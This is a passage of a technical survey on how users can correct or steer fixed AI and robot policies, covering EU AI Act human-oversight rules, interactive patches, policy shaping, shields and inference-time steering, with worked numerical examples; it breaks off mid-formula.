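European law on human oversight draws the line in a similar place. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has special requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that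 the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

Most of the oversight measures in Article 14 of the EU AI Act help the overseer inspect the system. The rest let the overseer avoid using the system or take over from it. Suppose the overseer of a system that scores job applicants notices that it gives low scores to people with a gap between jobs. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to reverse the current applicant's score, but not that they be able to change how the system scores the next applicant with a gap.

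The article says overseers must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing" anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, but it doesn't mention any lasting change that they must be able to make. Addressing an anomaly could mean correcting it permanently, but overriding each bad output or switching the system off would also seem to count.

Other parts of the Act do let authorities require lasting changes. Under amendments signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to bring a system into line with the law. This does not help a user whose complaint is about taste rather than a breach of the law.

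Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

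### Patching a Super Mario bot

Some researchers have built the missing means of correction into the explanation. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) presents a tool that lets players repair a bot in a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* When the bot runs into an enemy, for example, the player can pause the game, go back to the frame where things went wrong, and ask why the bot didn't jump right. The program simulates two seconds of play after the bot's action and after the one the player asked about, then fills in a template with the differences. It also looks for a change in the scene that would have made the bot jump. In one case, the answer was that jumping would make no progress and would be worse in the long run, but that the bot would have jumped if a particular square had contained a pipe.

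The explanation is also a form, in which the player uses drop-down menus to choose which features of the scene matter, what the bot should do and what goal it should achieve, such as killing an enemy. The action and goal express what the player wants, and the features determine how widely it applies.

The system then trains a small policy, called a patch:

1. It sets up a practice environment that matches the chosen features and gives a reward only for the chosen goal.
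2. At first, the bot takes only the action that the player suggested. After that, it takes a random action with probability ψ and otherwise follows its old policy. ψ starts at 0.2 and goes up by 0.05 with each failure, so after four failures it is 0.4.
3. Practice ends when the bot has reached the goal three times, or has failed too often. The system computes a new policy from this experience and writes it into every state that matches the features.

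This takes between 5 and 30 seconds on a laptop, so the player can test the result almost immediately.

The last step can affect a large number of states. The bot's description of a scene consists of nine squares of terrain with three possible values each, six yes-or-no variables, and the horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest enemy, with seven possible values each. That makes 3⁹ × 2⁶ × 7² = 61,725,888 combinations, though many can never occur in the game. If a player specifies only the two distances, the patch covers one combination in 49, or about 1.26 million. These include states with a cliff nearby, so a jump that the bot practised on flat ground could become part of its policy beside a cliff.

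Thirteen people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning tried the system, eight of them with a background in computer science. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had designed a level in which the bot failed at three points, including one where it ran into enemies whenever there were coins above it. Twelve participants got the bot to finish the level, and fixing the three bugs took them 24.67 minutes on average. Only eight of the thirteen could make every change they wanted. The others were limited by the bot's description of the scene, or wanted goals that take longer to reach than the few seconds the system looks ahead.

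For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tried to fix the bugs by redesigning the reward and training eight new bots, which took 3 to 7 hours. Two of the bots still had every bug, and the other six had only the one with the coins. This suggests that patches can be much quicker than retraining and can repair some faults that a new reward doesn't.

It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed, because there was no control group that could submit patches without seeing them. Most participants said it was very important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began, but a timeline and a pause button might have let them do that without the explanations. The reported success rates also come only from the level with the known bugs, so they don't show whether the patches caused regressions elsewhere. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals for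 similar states can produce new unwanted behaviour.

### Asking which differences matter

When a robot fails, the method of Peng and colleagues asks the user to demonstrate the task once, which is simpler than providing an action and a goal. The method is called DFA, for diagnosis, feedback and adaptation. It looks for a counterfactual, a version of the scene with as few changes as possible in which the unmodified policy would have done what the user did. If a robot crashes when it tries to fetch a glass mug, the counterfactual might be the same room with a ceramic mug.

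Formally, the system describes the starting scene s₀ by concepts such as the colour or shape of each object, and chooses the edited scene s₀′ that solves

minimise the number of concepts that differ between s₀ and s₀′, subject to |aₜ′ − aₜʰ| < ε for every step t

where aₜ′ is the policy's action in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the user's action in the demonstration, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

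The user sees the two scenes and says whether the difference should matter for the task. If it shouldn't, the system makes a copy of the demonstration for every possible value of that concept and fine-tunes the policy on the copies. In one test environment, a simulated robot arm called VIMA, objects come in 81 colours, so one demonstration can become 81. The user's judgement therefore determines how broadly the correction applies.

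DFA would probably not help much with the red ball. The user would demonstrate the route to the blue ball on the left. The system would probably find that the agent takes the same route if the two balls swap colours, and would ask whether colour matters. Because it does, the system would make no copies of the demonstration and would have only the original to train on. The user can't give a more useful answer either. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a concept as irrelevant for one value or for all values, while a user might accept blue and green but not red, as the gridworld user does. DFA is much better suited to the glass mug, where the owner wants the robot to ignore a difference.

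People seem to need help with the diagnosis. In a pilot study, five people watched the simulated arm fail without seeing counterfactuals, and none could identify the relevant concepts better than chance. Two listed extra concepts to be safe, and three left some out because they didn't imagine how else the scene could vary.

The main study had 20 participants, who each judged 12 failures across VIMA and two simpler navigation environments. They guessed the cause after seeing the failure alone, then again after seeing a counterfactual. The second guesses were significantly more accurate in all three environments, with the largest improvement in VIMA, which has the most possible causes. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, since everyone saw the failure alone first. When the concept changed in the counterfactual was important to the task, as in "go to the blue object",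 participants recognised this 79% of the time. The researchers had assigned these preferences, so participants were applying a stated preference, which may be easier than working out their own.

Peng and colleagues then tested policies on shifts that the user would want the robot to ignore, and those fine-tuned with more accurate feedback performed better. But no participant took a robot through the whole process, so the results support each stage separately. A program supplied the demonstrations. For the fine-tuning, the researchers chose the correct concept as often as participants had identified it, and a random one otherwise. The results also depend on designers providing a list of concepts and a tool that can edit them in a scene, which would be difficult in a cluttered kitchen.

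Both systems still train because the user's answer doesn't say what to do at each step. "Kill the enemy by jumping" doesn't specify when to jump, and "the material doesn't matter" doesn't specify the gripper movements for a glass mug. Training fills in those details. Neither policy could take the user's statement as an input, so training had to change the policy itself. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi confine the change to matching states. Fine-tuning in DFA can change parameters throughout the network, so it is a small retraining by the definition used here, however little the user had to do.

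## Overrides, learned refinements and shields around a fixed policy

The most direct correction is an override, such as the gridworld user's "turn left". In the formula a = g(s, πₖ(s, x)), g returns the user's choice for one step and the policy's output after that, so the override does not change how later actions are chosen.

An override also indicates that the policy's choice in that state was wrong. A plain override discards this information, but Solomon and colleagues used it to choose among already trained policies. Another option is to keep the same policy and use the feedback to change g for longer than one step.

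### Counting approvals and disapprovals

The simplest feedback to store is a label of "right" or "wrong" for an action the agent has just taken. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat such labels as evidence about which action is correct. For each action in each state, let d be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and let C be the user's reliability, meaning the probability that any one label is correct. The chance that action a is right is then

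P(a) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

The formula starts from even odds. Suppose C = 0.8 and the user has disapproved of an action twice. If the action were right, the user would have made two mistakes, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it were wrong, both labels would be correct, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that the action is right is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.059. An approval and a disapproval cancel out, so only d, the difference between their counts, matters, and an action with no labels stays at 0.5.

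To choose an action, the system multiplies each P(a) by the probability the policy gives that action, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the gridworld policy is less single-minded than before, and picks up the red ball with probability 0.7 and moves on with probability 0.3. After two disapprovals of picking up, the products are

- pick up: 0.7 × 0.059 = 0.041
- move on: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150

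and dividing by their sum, 0.191, gives 0.22 for picking up and 0.78 for moving on.

The result depends heavily on C. This table gives the final probability of picking up the ball:

| Disapprovals | C = 0.8 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version in which only one action in each state is right. Disapproving of one action then counts in favour of the others, and the same two labels give 0.13 and 0.87.

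### Applying the rule to a fixed policy

Griffith and colleagues devised the rule for agents that are still learning. They multiplied P(a) by the agent's own estimate, based on its experience, of how likely each action was to be the best. If a fixed policy gives each action a probability, those probabilities can replace the estimate without changing the arithmetic.

However, a fixed policy can't discover from its rewards that a label was mistaken, as a learning agent can. It may also give one action nearly all the probability. If it picks up the red ball with probability 0.999, a user with C = 0.8 has to disapprove six times before the agent becomes more likely to move on. If the agent always takes its top-scoring action, that action has probability 1, and no number of disapprovals will change the agent's choice.

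A 0.22 probability of picking up the ball at each step can also add up. If the agent faces the same choice with the same labels three times before it gets away from the ball, it leaves without the ball with probability 0.78³, or about 0.47, so it still picks up the ball in roughly half of such episodes.

This correction is very narrow because each label applies to one exact state. If the red ball is one cell further left on the next board, the agent is in a different state with no labels. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the tally with a neural network that generalises from labelled states to new ones. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average, but a label can now affect states other than the one it was given for.

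### Human teachers and silence

Griffith and colleagues used a program as the teacher in their experiments, so they could test what happens when the system has the wrong value for C, the reliability of the feedback. When the true reliability was 0.8 but the system assumed 0.55, the feedback had almost no effect. Assuming perfect reliability made the agents learn faster in these games, but they warn that overestimating C can produce a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

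*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the rule with 26 people, who watched videos of a Pac-Man game and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learning agent then used their labels with C set to 0.7. On one board, its average score over 1,000 games was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On the other board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413, in the same order. The people probably did better because the simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as bad.

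Participants gave no label about 30% of the time, so the system had to interpret silence. Treating it as approval worked better than treating it as disapproval, even for participants who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Cederborg and colleagues point out that the play in the videos was better than random, so approving of everything would also have helped.

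That assumption is risky for an agent with a persistent fault. Suppose the gridworld user sees the agent pick up a red ball ten times in the same state, complains twice and then gives up. If silence counts as approval, the eight silences outweigh the two complaints, so d is 8 − 2 = 6 and the probability of picking up the ball rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

The formula also treats the labels as independent. As Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, so four disapprovals from one person may be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

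### Learning which way to adjust an action

"Wrong" doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. When the action is a movement, a user can often give a direction, such as "more to the left", without knowing exactly how far. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use such directions to train a separate network that refines the actions of a fixed policy:

1. The policy proposes actions, and a trainer gives each one a direction of improvement h, or zero if the action is already good.
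2. The separate network, φ, learns to predict ε·h from the state and the action, where ε is a small step size.
3. When the robot is in use, the system starts with the policy's action a₀ and repeatedly computes aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ). It stops when the change becomes very small or it reaches a maximum number of steps.

Suppose a robot is about to walk straight ahead, but in this kind of situation the trainer kept answering "left", without having to name an angle, until the heading was 10° to the left. With ε = 2°, the network moves the heading by about 2° at a time and stops after five steps.

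Each step takes the action further from those the trainer originally labelled, so the network's errors can build up. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect more labels on the refined actions and retrain the network. They also limit how far a refined action can be from the policy's original choice.

They tested this on fully trained policies. In a simulated billiards game, they added a constant error to every shot, shifted the observed positions of the balls, or slightly changed the direction of gravity. The refinements could alter a shot by at most 1° in the first case and 0.3° in the other two. The system adapted about ten times faster than further reinforcement learning, but only further reinforcement learning eventually recovered all the lost performance.

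The other task was to get a simulated four-legged robot to a goal without collisions. The robot detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In one test, Schiavi and colleagues rotated the lidar readings by 15°, and in another they put the robot in a new environment with doorways, narrow corridors and thinner obstacles.

| Situation | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
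| Original conditions | 93% | 2% |
| Rotated lidar, no refinement | 72% | 24% |
| Rotated lidar, refinement up to 60° | 82% | 15% |
| New environment, no refinement | 68% | 4% |
| New environment, refinement up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| New environment, refinement up to 180° | 61% | 21% |

With 500 labels, the system recovered almost half of the performance the robot had lost when its lidar was rotated. In the new environment, it made performance worse. To find out why, Schiavi and colleagues replaced the network with a route planner and kept the same limits. The planner reached the goal 73% of the time when it could change the heading by up to 60°, and 93% of the time when it could change it by up to 180°. The robot needed large changes of direction, and the network could not learn these reliably.

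The last simulated test is the closest to a case where a user's tastes differ from the designers'. The original policy passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After about 500 labels in favour of one side, the robot chose that side 96% of the time, and its success rate rose from 80% to 83%.

In all these adaptation tests, a program supplied the directions. Schiavi and colleagues did give 500 labels by hand in under 40 minutes, but in a separate experiment, to help train a new policy. So we don't know how well the method would adapt a finished policy to an ordinary user's less consistent directions. The method also wouldn't help with the red ball, because "pick up" is a discrete action that can't be shifted slightly in one direction.

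### Asking strangers to repair a robot

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that break a stated constraint. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) distinguish between shields that operate while a policy is being learned and shields added to a finished policy. Theirs is the second kind, and it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. For the policy that picks up the red ball with probability 0.7, a ban on picking it up immediately changes that probability to 0 and raises the remaining 0.3 to 1, so the user doesn't have to keep disapproving.

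Experts usually write the constraints. van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, investigated whether people with little programming experience could supply them after a robot failed. Their simulated robot learned three tasks in one kitchen and then failed in another:

- It couldn't make a salad, because there were whole tomatoes but no tomato slices.
- It couldn't bake a cake, because there was almond flour but no wheat flour.
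- It couldn't deliver coffee, because it got stuck on a carpet.

For each failure, participants saw the kitchen, the actions the robot had taken and the one that failed. They had to explain in their own words why the robot had failed and give a general rule that would prevent this type of failure. They then tried to build the rule from visual programming blocks.

A pilot with 18 people led the researchers to add an animation of the robot getting stuck on the carpet, which had been hard to understand from a still picture. The main study had 28 participants, recruited online, who each saw all three failures. Two of the researchers judged the written answers:

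| Task | Explained the failure correctly | Gave a correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

Even people who had written a correct rule struggled to express it in blocks, so van Waveren and colleagues suggest that ordinary language suits non-experts better.

They turned the answers into three kinds of shield. For the salad, the shield replaces "fetch a tomato slice" with "fetch a tomato and chop it" whenever the original action would fail. For the cake, it replaces the missing ingredient with the suggested one. For the coffee, it removes actions that lead onto carpet, which leaves the allowed actions

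A_allowed(s) = {a : δ(s, a) ∈ S_desired}

where δ(s, a) is the state that follows action a and S_desired is the set of states without a failure. To apply this formula, the shield must be able to predict where each action leads.

### What the kitchen shields did

In a second set of experiments, van Waveren and colleagues retrained the robot with each shield switched on. With the correct shield, it learned to make the salad 30% faster than without one. It learned to bake the cake after 104 attempts on average, whereas the robot without a shield still hadn't learned reliably after 500. It learned the coffee task after 24 attempts on average, but never learned it without a shield. An expert could also get the coffee delivered by adding a penalty for carpet to the reward, but the robot then needed 25% more attempts than with the shield.

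These results are good evidence that simple advice can speed up retraining. They don't show what the three shields would do around a fixed policy, and their effects would probably differ. Replacing a missing tomato slice with a freshly cut one may leave the robot in a state it recognises, so it could carry on making the salad with its old policy. Almond flour on the counter is a state it never met in training, and because its policy is stored as a table, it has learned nothing about what to do there. With the old policy, the robot delivering coffee would keep trying to cross the carpet, and the shield would keep stopping it. It needs a route round the carpet, which it found by retraining.

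All three tasks also consist of actions that people have words for. A non-expert would find it much harder to correct the path of a gripper, and van Waveren and colleagues suggest breaking such movements into steps like "close gripper". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead learn a safety filter for a robot's movements from the people who use it.

### Constraints with the wrong scope

The gridworld filter that stopped the agent from picking up red balls was too broad and left it stuck in a corridor. In the coffee task, one participant's wrong rule was too narrow. It moved the robot down, right and up, which happened to get round the carpet in that kitchen. The robot learned fastest with this shield and earned a higher reward than with the correct one, so the wrong rule would have looked better in a test in the same kitchen. In a larger kitchen, the same moves might take the robot away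 from its goal. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing each new shield in varied scenarios before relying on it, which would also have exposed the problem in the corridor.

A user can also limit when a rule applies. *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays* (Brawer, Ghose and colleagues, 2023) combines one-off corrective actions with rules that are laid over a robot's policy and active only during certain intervals. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these overlays reduced the number of corrections users had to give, without permanently altering the policy. With such a rule, the gridworld user could lift the ban on red balls in the corridor and accept a score of −2.6 instead of −7.0.

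Angelopoulos and colleagues prevent over-broad rules differently. Their shield treats the user's wish, such as going round obstacles clockwise, as a preference. It substitutes the preferred action only if that action is safe and has an action value at least as high as that of the agent's choice. Otherwise the agent takes a feasible action, even if the user likes it less.

This works while an agent is still exploring, because it often chooses actions that are not the best by its own estimates. If a fixed policy always takes the action with the highest value, the preferred action can replace the policy's choice only when their values are tied. In the gridworld, turning left has a value of 3.2 under the training reward and picking up the red ball has 3.4, so the check that blocks harmful preferences would also block the user's preference for turning left, and the agent would pick up the ball.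 Switching to the user's reward doesn't help, since turning left then has a value of −2.8 and picking up the ball has −2.6.

Twenty-six people each tried four versions of a robot that was learning to navigate a grid, with and without the preference shield and with and without explanations. They rated the version with both as the most transparent overall. Ratings for the version with the shield but no explanations did not differ significantly from those for the version with neither. The ratings reflect how well participants felt they understood the robot, not how often it followed their preferences.

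### When people disagree

In policy shaping, one approval and one disapproval of the same action cancel out, and the policy behaves as if nobody had commented. This is reasonable if one of them was given by mistake, but if two members of a household disagree about red balls, the one who agrees with the base policy gets their way.

Van Waveren and colleagues tried to recognise wrong advice to the kitchen robot automatically by grouping the written answers according to how many words they shared. Correct answers tended to resemble one another more than wrong ones did. The method sorted 52 of the 55 correct answers properly, but it put 11 of the 29 wrong answers among the correct ones. The researchers also propose majority voting, asking other people to check a correction before the robot receives it, and screening out answers that mention actions the robot can't perform.

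For a constraint with a number in it, a system can combine people's answers. Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a set of lecture slides, describes a method by Marta and colleagues for setting how strict a shield is, such as how far a robot must stay from people. The system starts with a guess μ₀ and a variance σ₀² that expresses how uncertain the guess is. After n answers with average x̄ and variance σ², the new setting is

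μ = (μ₀/σ₀² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

Suppose the guess is 0.5 metres with a variance of 0.04. Two people want the robot to stay 0.6 metres away and two want 1.4 metres, so their preferred distances average 1.0 metres, with a variance of 0.16. The new setting is (12.5 + 25) / (25 + 25) = 0.75 metres.

In tests with simulated people, the shield's setting still settled on the right value when half the feedback was random, though it took longer. Those tests had a right value to find, and the disagreement was noise. In the example, the average of 0.75 metres is too far for two people and much too close for the other two. If they really want different distances, two separate settings would serve them better than one average. Majority voting has the same limitation, because it can establish a fact, such as that a tomato needs chopping, but not a personal preference, such as whether a user likes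 red balls.

### Blocked actions with no good substitute

When a shield replaces an action, the replacement may be no better than the original. One participant's rule for the salad was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were no tomato slices, so this triggered the shield again, which sent the robot back to fetch a plate, in an endless loop. A similar loop occurred with the cake. Van Waveren and colleagues propose counting how many times in a row a shield is triggered, so that the robot can detect such loops and ask for more help.

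A shield that only blocks actions relies on the policy for an alternative. If the policy gives the forbidden action a probability of 1, every action has a probability of zero once the shield blocks it. Anand and colleagues suggest first adding a small amount to the probability of every action. The probabilities left after blocking can then be rescaled to sum to 1, but the permitted actions are all equally likely, so the agent picks among them at random.

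In other cases, the policy has a good alternative but hardly ever takes it. A gridworld agent that can't pick up the red ball might keep turning back and forth in front of it. Anand and colleagues deal with this by adding rules about what must eventually happen, such as reaching the goal. Their shield counts the times the agent could have made progress but didn't, and adds γ times that count to the probability of the actions that would make progress. Suppose that walking away from the ball has probability 0.05, the other permitted actions total 0.95, and γ is 0.1. After ten missed chances, the figure for walking away is 0.05 + 1.0 = 1.05, and rescaling gives 1.05 / (1.05 + 0.95), or about 0.53. A user in a hurry can raise γ while the agent is running, but the shield then interferes more with the policy.

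Anand and colleagues prove that an agent with this shield will satisfy all its rules if it starts in a state from which that is possible. To find those states, the system needs a map of where each action can lead, but not the probabilities or the rewards. Such a map is easy to draw up for a gridworld but much harder for a real kitchen. They also prove that the shield can keep its average interference as small as desired, but only when the rules don't forbid any actions.

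In the corridor, no shield can satisfy both "never pick up a red ball" and "reach the goal". The system could detect this conflict from the map as soon as the user adds the first rule, before the agent spends 70 steps in front of the ball. The user would still have to decide which rule to give up.

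## Steering a frozen robot policy while it runs

Many recent robot policies can produce a different motion each time they run, even in the same situation, so an alternative is often available when a user dislikes one motion. In inference-time steering, the user influences which motion the robot carries out while the policy runs, without changing the policy's parameters.

### Policies that produce many motions

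Generative policies learn from human demonstrations to produce similar motions. They usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a chunk covers 1.5 seconds, and the robot requests a new one every half second.

A diffusion policy begins with a chunk of random numbers, called noise. In a process called denoising, a network repeatedly estimates how to make the chunk look more like a real motion, and the system changes it slightly in that direction, until a smooth motion is left. Flow matching, a closely related method, also turns noise into a motion in small steps. The resulting motion depends on the starting noise. For example, if some demonstrators went round a vase on the left and others on the right, different starting noise can send the robot round different sides.

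Autoregressive policies build a chunk of actions one token at a time, as a language model builds a sentence. Each token is a code from a fixed vocabulary. The policy draws it at random, with probabilities that depend on the camera images, the instruction and the earlier tokens, so a different early token can lead to a different motion.

Schiavi and colleagues' refinement network shifts an action after the policy has produced it. If the policy is generative, a user can also choose among motions it already produces, without changing its parameters.

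### Combining the policy with the user's wish

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, describe steering with Bayes' rule:

p(τ | φ) ∝ p(τ) · p(φ | τ)

Here τ is a trajectory (a whole motion) and φ is the user's wish. The base policy produces the motion with probability p(τ), and p(φ | τ) measures how well the motion fits the wish. As in policy shaping, multiplying the two and rescaling gives the steered probabilities.

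Suppose a robot is clearing a table and the user points at the top shelf, which is just above the microwave. With made-up numbers:

| Where the robot puts the bowl | Base probability | Fit to the wish | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| Counter | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.19 |
| Microwave | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.62 |
| Top shelf | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

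Steering of this kind can make a rare motion common, but it can't create a motion that the policy never produces. The user wanted the object on the top shelf, but the base policy never puts anything there, so the probability of that placement stays at zero however strongly the user insists. The object will most likely end up at the microwave instead.

A motion can be new even when the policy has learned all its parts. Pan and colleagues' ReStruct has a frozen low-level controller and a map of the task's stages, learned from demonstrations. A vision-language model turns the user's request into a temporal-logic formula, similar to those in ASQ-IT, and the system removes every route through the map that violates the formula. In one test, a real robot had to sort cans into bowls in combinations it had not seen, such as a red can with a blue bowl. ReStruct succeeded in all 32 trials, while π0.5,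 a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 43.8% of the time when given the request as text. But ReStruct needs a policy with this structure, and Pan and colleagues say that converting other policies to it reduces performance. It also can't produce a skill that nobody demonstrated.

### Picking from a batch

The simplest way to steer is to generate several motions and carry out the one that best fits the user's wish. If a motion has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in a batch of n is

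1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the user wants the bowl in the microwave, and the policy samples that motion with probability 0.05. A batch of 5 samples includes it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and a batch of 50 includes it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If a task requires six such choices in a row, batches of 50 will include the wanted motion at every step only 62% of the time.

The robot can't take long over each batch of candidate actions. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a workstation with one graphics card generated five candidates while controlling a robot 15 times a second. Checking them took less than a millisecond, but the time needed to generate them rises in proportion to their number. The robot gets a new batch soon afterwards, but by then it may already have begun a wrong movement, such as heading for the sink.

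Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, point out that picking from a batch of candidate actions works poorly for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. It works better when the policy can produce good actions but often selects the wrong one, as described in *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025).

### Six ways to use a point, a sketch or a push

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to steer a frozen policy. Users could click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path, or physically move the robot's arm. For a point or a sketch, the system computes a distance ξ between a motion and the user's input. For a point, ξ is the average distance from that point to the positions along the motion, and for a sketch, it is the sum of the distances between matching positions on the motion and the sketch. A motion's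 fit to what the user wants is proportional to e^(−ξ), so closer motions fit better.

| Method | How the user's input affects the motion |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | It has no effect; this is the baseline |
| Output perturbation | The user's movement replaces the start of the motion, and the policy supplies the rest |
| Post-hoc ranking | The system generates a batch and picks the closest motion |
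| Biased initialisation | Denoising starts from the user's input with noise added |
| Guided diffusion | Every denoising step also moves the chunk towards the input |
| Stochastic sampling | As in guided diffusion, but the system repeats each step several times before reducing the noise further |

The code for the last two methods differs in only four lines. According to Wang and colleagues, however, guided diffusion approximates a weighted sum of the policy's distribution and the user's wish, while stochastic sampling approximates their product. In the table about the bowl, the top shelf has 0.64 once the fit column is rescaled to add up to 1. Averaging that with its base probability of 0 gives 0.32, so the robot would attempt a motion it never learned about a third of the time. The product leaves the top shelf at 0 and makes the microwave the most likely choice.

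The first test used a simulated maze and 100 sketches, some of which went through walls. Stochastic sampling lowered the average distance to the sketch from 0.28 to 0.12 and kept the collision rate at 1%. Guided diffusion lowered it to 0.18, with collisions in 6% of cases. Wang and colleagues also tried a policy that produces nearly the same motion every time. Picking the best of 32 motions from this policy left the distance unchanged at 0.26.

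### The cost of obeying the user

Stronger steering made the robot more likely to attempt what the user asked, but also more likely to fail at it. In a simulated block-stacking task, ranking a batch of sampled motions led the robot to choose the intended block 33% of the time, and it never failed to pick or place a block. With strong guidance at every denoising step, it chose the intended block 86% of the time, but only 15% of its attempts to pick or place a block succeeded. When the guidance was switched off halfway through denoising, the robot chose the intended block 83% of the time, and it both chose correctly and succeeded 67% of the time. The early steps roughly determine where the motion goes, and the policy can then work out the details without interference.

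Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off on a real robot in a toy kitchen. The user watched the robot begin one skill and tried to make it switch to another:

| Steering method | Did what the user asked | Carried out its action successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion, kept weak | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Moving the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

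The robot followed the user's intent most often when the user moved its arm by hand, but it completed the intended task less often than with no steering. A push can leave the arm in a position unlike any in the demonstrations, and the policy is unreliable from there.

Stochastic sampling gave the best result in the last column, but it also increased the robot's overall failure rate from 10% to 27%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user minds getting the wrong action. Suppose a successful right action is worth 1 to the user, a successful wrong action is worth v, and any failure is worth 0. The average value is then 0.34 + 0.56v without steering and 0.55 + 0.18v with stochastic sampling. Steering is better only if v is below about 0.55, so a user with only a slight preference about which bowl goes first would get better results without it.

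Wang and colleagues left a user study for future work, so these results compare the methods but don't show how easily ordinary people could use them.

Steering becomes harder when the user's wishes conflict. In a block-stacking test in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026), one existing way of combining wishes reduced task success to 0%. The paper's own method, which corrects for the conflicts, raised success from a baseline of 9% to 61%. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, instead let the user rank the wishes, so that avoiding collisions can take priority over keeping to the left. Their system adjusts the motion to satisfy a lower-ranked wish only in ways that, to a close approximation, don't interfere with a higher-ranked one.

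Another way to stay within what a policy does well is to change only the noise it starts from. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, search for starting noise that leads to a motion satisfying constraints such as avoiding collisions. The policy still generates the whole motion. The search also favours noise similar to what the policy usually receives, since very unusual noise could lead to a poor motion. They report more success with this search than with picking from a batch of samples.

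Users may find it easier to show what they don't want. Du and Song's system accepts pictures of good and bad outcomes. A separate model predicts how the current chunk will turn out, and guidance moves the chunk towards the good outcomes and away from the bad ones. In simulated tasks with drawers, switches and similar objects, the robot did what the pictures showed 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as without steering. Du and Song also report getting a real robot to do something new. This is consistent with Bayes' rule because the prediction model had learned from additional data and guidance can push a motion outside the policy's usual range.

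### Replacing the first few action tokens

An autoregressive policy has no denoising steps to guide, but a user can replace some of its tokens. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, did this with π0-FAST, an autoregressive model from Physical Intelligence:

1. The user presses one of six keys, for left, right, forward, back, up or down.
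2. The system works out how fast each joint must turn to move the gripper that way, and repeats those speeds for all ten steps of a chunk.
3. It converts the chunk into tokens and puts the first few at the start of the policy's output.
4. The policy generates the remaining tokens, taking the inserted ones into account along with the camera images and the instruction.

This works because of how the model encodes motion. For each joint, it uses a discrete cosine transform, which describes the ten speeds as a mixture of slow and fast variations:

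Âₖ = Σₜ Aₜ cos(π(t + ½)k / 10)

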